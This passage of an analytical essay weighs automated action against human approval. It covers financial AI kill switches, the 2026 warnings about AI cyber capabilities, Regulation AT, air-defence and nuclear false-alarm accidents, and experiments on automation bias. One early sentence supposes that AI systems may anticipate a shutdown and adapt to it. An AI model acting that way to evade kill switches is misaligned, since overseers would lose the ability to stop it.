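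Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, doubts that kill switches would work. A traditional circuit breaker only suspends trading, but firms may come to depend on AI for so much that turning it off would do more damage than leaving it on. AI systems may also anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it, much as human investors in China did in 2016, when they apparently sold early because they expected the market to close. Dependence is the more serious problem. A regulator could test whether a firm's kill switch is usable by making the firm practise running for a day without its AI.

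### The cyber warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The same article cites reports, based on unnamed sources, that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman had warned bank chief executives about the model. An industry group convened by the Bank of England, however, said on 22 April that the financial sector was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026).

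In May the British Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said in a joint statement that the best AI models already exceed the cyber abilities of a skilled practitioner, and work faster and more cheaply. In one test behind such claims, Britain's AI Security Institute asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to work out how a piece of software functions without seeing its source code. A human expert needs about 12 hours to do this. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds, which is about 70 times faster. The latest models also completed both of the institute's simulated attacks on small company networks.

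But nobody was defending those networks. The Bank of England cautions that the tests don't show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended bank. The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, acknowledges in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that there are few data on real-world use, although it finds the available evidence consistent.

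The evidence that AI can find software flaws is much stronger. By 22 May, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain it. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, about 20 times its normal rate. These are successes for defenders, but every fix creates work for the banks that use the software. Attackers can also look for the same flaws, and models that anyone can download and run may be only four to eight months behind the best ones.

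The Bank of England considers three scenarios. In the best, defenders use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, though the pace of repairs still causes errors and outages. In the middle one, large banks cope but an attack on a shared supplier disrupts several of them at once, a danger the IMF has also emphasised. In the worst, attackers get better models quickly, unfixed flaws pile up, and payments or trading fail at many firms together.

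Bailey, who also chairs the FSB, took these worries to the G20 in August. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) warns that AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk. He wants authorities to support the safe release of models, and he wants financial firms to make sure they can recover from an attack. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, report that in November he called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing new models before and after release.

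The authorities have mostly warned, consulted and issued guidance. The FSB's draft practices for firms adopting AI are not mandatory (Linklaters, *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, 2026). In April a British parliamentary committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under financial supervision before the end of the year. Some of the longest delays were in government, so none of this suggests that human approval was the main obstacle to a faster response.

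### Which defences act alone

The British joint statement says firms should consider automated and AI-enabled defences that work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. Many defensive steps are already automated. Software blocks malicious e-mails and suspicious card payments without human approval, and security programs can disconnect an infected laptop from a company's network within seconds. People still decide on other steps, such as closing a payment system.

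The break-even condition for removing approval explains most of this division. As before, L is the cost of a missed threat, H is the cost of a false alarm, a is the share of real threats that get through because of the delay, and b is the share of false alarms that a person would stop. The numbers are invented.

| | Isolate one laptop | Close a payment system |
|---|---|---|
| L | £100,000 | £2 billion |
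| a | 50% | 10% |
| H | £200 | £500 million |
| b | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that must be real for automatic action to pay | 0.4% | 69% |

An employee whose laptop is cut off by mistake loses an hour or two, so automatic isolation is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 280 is real. If a payment system is shut down by mistake, people can't complete house purchases, companies can't pay wages, and banks that were expecting money may be unable to pay others. A program that isolates laptops automatically should therefore need a person's approval before it isolates the server that settles a bank's payments.

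An automatic shutdown would also help some attackers. Somebody who wants to stop payments could trigger the shutdown by convincingly imitating an attack, without having to break into the payment system. The Bank of England lists the precautionary shutdown of a shared service among the ways disruption could spread, so a defensive measure can cause part of the crisis it is meant to prevent.

Counter-attack is different because it is illegal for private firms almost everywhere. American and British law make it a crime to break into someone else's computer, with no general exception for victims of an attack. The ban makes sense because attackers usually work through hijacked computers, so a bank that strikes back automatically may disable a hospital's server. Striking back quickly would also add little, since blocking the hijacked computer protects the bank just as fast.

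The argument for speed is strongest for software repair, which falls between these cases. Breeden points out that when a supplier releases a patch (a correction to its software), attackers can study it to find the flaw. They then know about the flaw for every day that a bank spends testing the patch. Before a fix goes live, staff have to rule out false alarms, judge how serious the flaw is, find the affected systems and test the change. The Bank of England observes that the delay from each manual step becomes more harmful if AI speeds up the attackers.

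However, a hasty patch can do as much damage as an attack. The FSB (2026) warned in June that patching may add to problems "if rushed or poorly executed". The best-known example is from July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many companies spent days repairing their machines by hand.

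The company had sent the update to customers' machines automatically, so this was an automatic defence that failed. Having a person approve the update on each computer would not have been a practical safeguard, because that person could not have seen the fault. Sending it to 1% of the computers first and waiting an hour would probably have kept the damage to under 100,000 of them. That safety delay requires no human approval. Banks can similarly automate much of their testing, which saves time without skipping the tests.

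Firms and authorities can also reduce L. Breeden asks whether important firms should be able to rebuild their systems from nothing, or keep completely separate backups, and whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukrainian banks have arranged to do in wartime. A good backup makes it less dangerous to spend ten minutes finding out whether an alarm is real, just as spare ships let a navy wait before it retaliates.

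### Regulation AT and the secrecy of trading code

Speed is also said to be a reason against disclosure. This claim can be tested against a dispute in the United States, where the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, tried to get access to the source code of trading algorithms and gave up after almost five years.

The proposal, Regulation AT (for "automated trading"), dates from December 2015. It would have made many algorithmic traders register with the CFTC even if they handled no customers' money, and it prescribed particular risk controls, according to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020). Most controversially, firms would have had to keep their source code in repositories that CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena (a legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court), according to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal; Proposes Principles-Based Electronic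 Trading Risk Framework*.

The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016. Fewer traders would have had to register, and staff would have needed a subpoena or a "special call" approved by the commissioners to see any code. The main objection remained, because staff could still obtain code without a subpoena. The revision "did little to assuage" the market's concerns, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*. Greenberg Traurig's *CFTC Cancels and Replaces Proposed Regulation AT* (2020) reports that the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal on 25 June 2020.

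The dispute centred on secrecy. A firm's code contains its trading strategy, which a competitor who saw the code could copy or trade against. The FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* quotes CFTC commissioner Brian Quintenz, who called the plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach because it would have given the agency firms' intellectual property without a subpoena. Opponents also raised security concerns, since a regulator holding many firms' code is an attractive target for thieves. This worry is reasonable, though the revised proposal partly addressed it by leaving the code with the firms until the CFTC asked for it.

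Speed was hardly an issue in the dispute over Regulation AT. No order would have had to wait while an official read the code. The risk controls could have slowed orders slightly, but critics objected that they were too prescriptive. The dispute therefore shows that firms may fight hard against disclosure even when it would not slow them down. Anyone who says that an industry moves too fast for disclosure should have to explain which action the disclosure would delay.

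The CFTC withdrew Regulation AT and instead proposed principles that require exchanges to have rules for preventing, detecting and limiting disruptions. Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles, questioned what the principles would do differently.

The European Union requires more disclosure than these principles do, but less than Regulation AT would have. Since January 2018 a firm that trades by algorithm has had to notify its national regulator. The regulator can then demand a description of the firm's strategies, its trading limits, its main risk controls, and details of how it tests its systems. High-frequency traders must also keep a record of every order in sequence, including cancelled ones. The list does not mention source code. Fast trading has continued in Europe under these rules, so a regulator can require a good deal of disclosure without stopping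 it.

The European approach may also be more useful. A regulator could not have learned from Knight Capital's code that a technician had failed to update one of eight servers, but might have found out by asking how the firm tested and installed its software. An AI agent's code is even less informative, because the agent's behaviour depends mostly on what the model learned in training. Even the firm may be unable to describe the agent's strategy reliably. Regulators would then have to rely on the order records and tests of how the agent behaves in a falling market.

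## Accident records from air defence and nuclear warning

Warships and missile batteries record what their sensors detect, much as exchanges record orders. After several fatal mistakes, investigators compared these recordings with the crews' testimony, sometimes second by second. One American crew did not fire at a jet that was attacking it, and others mistakenly shot down an airliner and two friendly aircraft.

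### Four minutes on the USS Stark

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi fighter hit the American frigate USS Stark with two Exocet anti-ship missiles. The attack killed 37 sailors, and the ship never fired a shot. The timeline comes from the Navy's formal investigation, released in redacted form (US Navy, 2018), and from the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
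| 20:58 | The ship's radar picks up the jet about 130 km away |
| 21:02 | The jet's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
| 21:03 | A sailor asks to radio a warning, and the officer in charge tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards the ship from 60 km away, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile from about 42 km; the officer notices the turn and sends for the captain |
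| 21:08 | The jet fires again; the crew radios two warnings and arms the decoy launchers |
| 21:09 | The first missile hits, followed by the second 20 to 30 seconds later |

The crew had about four minutes to respond after the jet turned and two after it fired. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby the whole time. Its operator had gone to the toilet at 20:50, and no weapons control officer was at his post when the attack began.

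In automatic mode, the gun could have fired even though nobody had recognised the attack. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept it in manual because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Even in automatic, the gun might not have worked, because it had intermittently failed one of its tests, the crew hadn't fired it since March, and the missiles may have approached along the edge of its blind zone.

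No rule made the Stark's crew wait, although the ship is often the first example people give of the danger of hesitating. The rules of engagement made the captain responsible for defending his ship and stated that the United States did not intend to absorb a first attack. The officer in charge didn't expect one, because Iraq was practically an ally and its aircraft had flown about 330 attack missions in nine months without attacking an American warship.

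Three days earlier, an Iraqi jet had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Coontz asked the pilot to identify himself when he was 39 nautical miles (72 km) away. While waiting for an answer, the crew turned the ship so that its weapons could be aimed at the jet, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. They kept control of the weapons throughout. The Stark attack is therefore better evidence for preparing a crew early than for removing human approval.

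False alarms had also weakened the ship's defences. An operator had switched off the sound that warned of incoming missiles because it went off too easily and distracted him.

Navy investigators concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Brindel, who lost his command, admitted that the watch had made mistakes but mainly blamed the ship's radars and electronics, according to the newspaper's *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*. The Navy also changed its rules of engagement, which affected events in the Gulf a year later.

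### The USS Vincennes and a climbing airliner

The revised rules stressed that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before responding. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes reviews by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region.

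The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the aircraft. He had heard of a possible threat about four minutes before that decision, and Crist estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, tracked the airliner correctly. But an operator using a separate device picked up a military identification code and announced that the aircraft was an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the device didn't follow a moving target unless the operator adjusted it. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The airliner did not answer the ship's warnings.

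The officer advising Rogers on air defence asked to shoot when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away. Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. In the 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. The air-defence officer could have seen the climb on his console, but he passed the report on without checking it. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the people who gave it to him.

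A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that the cause was scenario fulfilment, in which people reject information that doesn't fit what they expect. The crew had received warnings of a possible Iranian attack that weekend and believed they were watching one.

Crist thought the false report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and could have attacked from its actual height. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude report would not have saved the airliner.

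Aegis had good data, but it couldn't recognise types of aircraft, and people had entered the label "F-14". An automatic mode that relied on this label would have made the same mistake, perhaps sooner. Rogers waited until the airliner was about nine miles away. It was covering five or six nautical miles a minute, so the wait gave his crew roughly two more minutes to discover the error, but they didn't discover it.

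Software could instead have compared the spoken report with the radar track and warned of the discrepancy without adding any delay. Crowe recommended something similar. The large screens Rogers relied on couldn't show live altitude, and Crowe wanted the Navy to examine ways to make them show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He also wanted senior air-defence officers to check important reports, and Crist proposed testing how stress affects crews. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the secretary of defense had it withdrawn.

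The two incidents illustrate Schelling's trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. After the Stark, American commanders had good reason to demand less evidence before firing, but we can't tell whether Rogers would have waited under the old rules, since they already gave captains the right to defend their ships.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003 the US Army used Patriot, a ground-based missile system, to protect the forces invading Iraq from ballistic missiles. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found faults in almost every part of the system.

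The Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Army had programmed the computer with very broad criteria to cover such missiles from all over the world, although only the types Iraq might have had were relevant. The battery also sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show, so it didn't answer.

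The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Three minutes passed between the wrong classification and the destruction of the aircraft, according to The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities*, on an Australian Army website. A person launched the missile, so a human was formally in the loop. But the Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not concentrated on recognising false alarms. Such training probably led to what researchers would call automation bias.

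The Ministry of Defence found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. The battery was also operating "autonomously", meaning that it worked separately from other units, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about the aircraft around them. Better communications might have saved the Tornado without changing who approved firing.

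Another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*). This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, automation played a larger role than in the earlier shootdown. A commander ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. A third incident began with a human error, when the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

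The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted better identification equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British inquiry led to similar changes, including an identification check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of equipment failure.

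A separate report by US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defence" and within the existing rules, according to FlightGlobal. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, objected to those rules in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, asking why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when the coalition controlled the skies.

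### The engagements nobody investigates

Inquiries usually follow disasters. Nobody opens one when a Phalanx in automatic mode correctly ignores a helicopter, or when an officer looks at his screen again and recognises an airliner. We therefore can't use three or four famous accidents to work out how often people or machines make mistakes, or which of them makes more. The findings may also be biased, because investigators already know the outcome and armed forces have an interest in how they judge their own crews.

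The Patriot record is a partial exception because the Defense Science Board gives totals. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two of the aircraft.

That is about one mistake per 20,000 flights, which is an excellent rate. But two of these eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft, which is alarming. This second measure is closer to q in the break-even condition, the share of alarms that are real. A very reliable classifier can still have a low q when almost everything it classifies is friendly.

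The totals are more useful when divided by type of alarm. Crews correctly identified nine of the ten targets they engaged as ballistic missiles. The Board mentions no real anti-radiation missile, but a false alarm for one led a crew to shoot down the Tornado. The sample is tiny, but on this evidence a battery might reasonably respond automatically to ballistic missile alarms and require more evidence for anti-radiation missile alarms. Crews would still need to respond quickly to anti-radiation missiles in a war where the enemy used them.

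### Why automatic defence is widely accepted

Despite these accidents, navies and armies still use automatic modes to defend ships and bases, both because there is little time to decide and because of the kind of target. A Phalanx is meant to destroy missiles, so it can select them by speed and direction and doesn't have to determine whether a person is a combatant. The short decision time isn't a sufficient reason by itself, since a soldier who meets a stranger in a doorway may have even less time.

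The area a weapon covers also matters. A ship's gun with a range of a few kilometres can only hit what comes close, and the captain can tell aircraft to stay away or switch the gun off when they have to come near. Because an attacker chooses to send a missile into that area, the gun is left with a much narrower decision than a machine sent out to look for targets. American policy exempts some defensive systems from senior review for similar reasons.

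Calling a system defensive still does not guarantee that it is safe. The Vincennes and the battery that shot down the Tornado were both defending themselves, but they fired missiles, which reach much further than guns, into airspace full of aircraft that were entitled to be there.

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but can't replace human judgment in close combat on the ground. He acknowledges that people also make mistakes. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his platoon to open fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. The platoon fired at the wrong location and wounded two American Rangers.

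Ramos is right that a street is harder to interpret than the sky, but he understates how hard the sky can be. Flight 655 was inside a commercial air corridor, and the Tornado was following the published procedure for returning to base. The difficulty depends on how many harmless things in the area resemble the target. There may be none over an empty ocean, but there were many over Kuwait in 2003. Ramos also thinks that AI that flagged contradictions might have prevented his own mistake, much as it might have helped on the Vincennes.

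### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms too, but in the known cases people recognised them in time. When the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, thought an attack was possible, he called a conference of senior officers to assess the threat. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists five such conferences in the eight months from October 1979, none of which concerned an actual attack.

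In October 1979 a piece of an old rocket registered on radar as a missile. On 9 November, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet attack because simulated data had got into the live system. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four real missiles for training, and one appeared at first to be heading for the United States. On 3 and 6 June, a faulty component generated false reports of attack.

Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, received a phone call at night telling him that Soviet missiles were on their way. He was about to wake Carter when NORAD found that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, a former aide to Brzezinski, wrote in his memoirs that the president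 would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

On 3 June the indications lasted about 30 minutes. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* reports that bomber crews began manning their aircraft and that screens showed two missiles, then none, then 200. Different command posts saw different numbers, which strongly suggested a computer fault. The officers could also check the satellites and radars that supplied the data, and these had detected no attack. They used the time to look for independent evidence, which nobody on the Vincennes did for the altitude.

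The repairs did not rule out further false alerts. NORAD built a separate site for testing software, so that test data could not reach the live system again, and added error checks to its messages. But the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to Carter, says that a program installed after 3 June to recognise the fault did not immediately do so when the fault returned on 6 June. The GAO concluded that some false alerts could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". In 1985 it testified that false events were still occurring, according to the summary in its *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*.

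The best-known Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but Petrov had only minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm.

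Petrov later said he had thought the Americans would not start a war with only five missiles, and that he had not fully trusted the new system. Ground radars later detected nothing. Soviet investigators traced the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds, and engineers reportedly changed the system to cross-check its data. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork.

Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything, so we can't know that a different report would have led to war. The story also depends heavily on what he and his former commander said years later, since the Soviet Union published no inquiry like those into the American accidents. But he used knowledge the computer lacked about what a real attack would look like. His reasoning was also fallible, because an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. The successes of 1979 to 1983 are a biased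 sample of another kind, because if anyone had failed to stop a false alarm, there might have been no one left to report it.

### Launch under attack and Perimeter

A nuclear-armed state can plan for launch under attack, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The argument for this sounds like the argument for an automatic naval gun. Missiles in fixed silos may be destroyed if they aren't launched in time, and an attack from a submarine close to the coast might come with only 10 or 15 minutes' warning.

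However, the naval gun destroys the incoming missile and may save the ship, whereas a retaliatory launch doesn't stop any incoming warheads. It preserves the ability to retaliate with silo-based missiles, but a country with submarines hidden at sea could still retaliate hours later even if it lost those missiles. In the break-even condition, L is therefore the additional loss from having fewer missiles left, not the loss of the cities under attack. H is the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake.

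Suppose H is 100 times L and a person would stop every false alarm. Even if waiting for that person always meant losing the silos, an automatic launch would make sense only if at least 99% of alarms were real. If H were only ten times L, the threshold would still be 91%. L is larger for a state whose submarines are few or easy to find, because losing the silos might leave it unable to retaliate at all. Such a state has a serious problem, but it can reduce L by hiding or moving its missiles.

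The Soviet Union partly automated its retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand. Former Soviet officers have described how it was meant to work. The leadership would activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but apparently rejected it.

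The system delegated authority in advance, but it was meant to give people more time. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch because of a doubtful warning. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, defended it on these grounds.

Perimeter relied on detecting explosions rather than on predicting that missiles were coming, so a reflection from clouds could not have triggered it. A single nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have looked more like an attack, especially to officers in a bunker who couldn't reach anyone to ask. The system may have reassured Soviet leaders, but because the Soviet Union kept it secret, it could not deter an American president who didn't know it existed.

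## Experiments on human approval and on AI in simulated crises

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can count how often a second look saves an aircraft, because they know the right answer to every question they set and can show the same picture to hundreds of people. Their results give a rough idea of b, the term in the break-even condition for the share of a machine's false alarms that a person would stop. In other experiments, AI models run a simulated crisis without a person involved.

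### How people respond to a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the ten rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

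Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the rate was about 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with some, and 16% for those with the most. People who know a little about AI may trust it most because they have heard about its abilities but not its failures.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, since the advice may be right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whom people trust than about how well a trained operator would check a machine.

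Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, came closer to the military case by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original test. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

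The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. We can use these numbers to estimate very roughly how many of the AI's errors each group would catch. If cadets can identify 77% of aircraft by themselves, and wrong advice misleads them in another 8% of cases, they catch about 69% of the errors. The same calculation gives 34% for civilians. Both figures are probably too high, because the practice rounds had no time limit. But in both groups, more errors would get through because people couldn't identify the aircraft than because they followed the AI's wrong advice. Practice at recognising aircraft might therefore help more than warnings about automation bias.

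Kahn and colleagues also looked for the opposite mistake, which they call algorithm aversion, where people stick with their own answer when the AI's advice is correct. They report it in about 45% of trials in both groups and conclude that it is much more common than automation bias. This figure is hard to interpret because the trials they counted seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. They analysed 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had.

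Their historical example is also doubtful. They write that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification, but Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the source was well tested, while this made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is sensible, but it depends on somebody having tested the system and told them the results. An armed force that skips tests to save a few months may therefore also make the person who approves each strike less useful.

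We can't be sure that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered, took the test three years later than the civilians and knew more about AI. The gap in following wrong advice remained when Kahn and colleagues controlled for knowledge of AI, practice scores, age and sex, which makes training a plausible explanation. The experiment didn't test cadets who had been awake for 30 hours or who thought that a mistake would kill someone.

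### The missing measurement of time

Neither experiment shows what a shorter time limit does by itself. In the harder rounds, participants had less time, but the picture also completely hid one of the three features, the tail. Horowitz and Kahn found that people in all nine countries changed their answers three to four percentage points more often in those rounds. The cause may have been the shorter time or the hidden tail. When a feature is missing, following the advice may also be the best choice.

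Horowitz and Kahn did not try to separate the two because they regard it as established that time pressure increases automation bias. They are probably right about the direction, but a commander who has to set a time limit needs to know the size of the effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 40% of the errors in 10 seconds. A navy has a reason to pay for a radar that gives him another 50 seconds if he would then catch 70%, but not if he would catch only 42%. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, and we don't know how much a second minute would have helped.

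### When a person makes the result worse

A person who checks a machine can add errors as well as remove them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. To compare results across different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

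People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, and approving a strike is a task of this kind.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One of the experiments had people and the same kind of AI advice in two quite different tasks:

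| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine.

This is the best experimental evidence for removing human approval in some cases. AI has improved a lot since 2023, so it is probably now better than people at more tasks. But someone has to find out which is better before deciding whether to remove approval. For a new weapon, that requires the tests that officials in a hurry want to shorten.

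The measure also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are in war. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. A reviewer blocks five of the wrong ones but also nine of the 90 right ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, but wrongful strikes fall from ten to five. The review is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target. That is surely true if the targets are lorries that the army could attack tomorrow, but it may well be false if they are missiles heading for a ship.

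Vaccaro and colleagues want better ways of combining people and AI. In over 95% of the systems they reviewed, the AI gave advice on the whole question and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work beforehand so that each side did the part it was better at. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be chance. An air-defence battery that responds automatically to ballistic missiles and leaves doubtful aircraft to its crew divides the work in a similar way.

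Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's recommendation to people and showing them how confident the AI was in it, made no significant difference on average. A commander who gets twenty targets in twenty minutes is therefore unlikely to choose much better if each one comes with a written explanation.

### Approval as an alibi

Some critics think weak human approval is worse than none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green makes this argument about the algorithms governments use in high-stakes decisions. Citing evidence that people often fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes, he argues that requiring human oversight does little to prevent harm but makes officials and the public less worried about adopting the algorithm. An agency can then buy a flawed system, assign someone to oversee it, and avoid responsibility when it goes wrong.

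This could happen in an armed force. A general might defend a targeting system by saying that an officer approves every strike. If a strike killed the wrong people, the general could blame the officer, and the supplier could point out that a human made the final decision, even though the officer had only a minute for each target. Critics of the brief target reviews reported from Gaza have raised a similar concern.

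But removing the officer would leave the system just as flawed and take away the one person who sometimes catches its errors. The general could also no longer use the officer as an excuse. Green does not recommend removing people. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and he wants the public to have a say. This is a form of advance approval, so Green's proposal gives little support to an official who wants to drop both the review of a weapon and the approval of each strike.

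His criticism is a problem for people who want to keep a human in the loop without checking what that person contributes. A ministry could publish how often its officers reject the software's recommendations, but a rejection rate of 1% could mean either that the software is excellent or that the officers aren't paying attention. The ministry would learn more by inserting false targets during exercises and counting how many the officers stop. Airports test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. If officers catch almost none of the false targets, the ministry should give them more time, better information or a different job.

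### Games between machines

Testing what machines do without human approval is harder, because researchers cannot stage a real crisis. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a war game at RAND, an American research organisation. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems, and during the conflict they changed how much freedom the systems had in order to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

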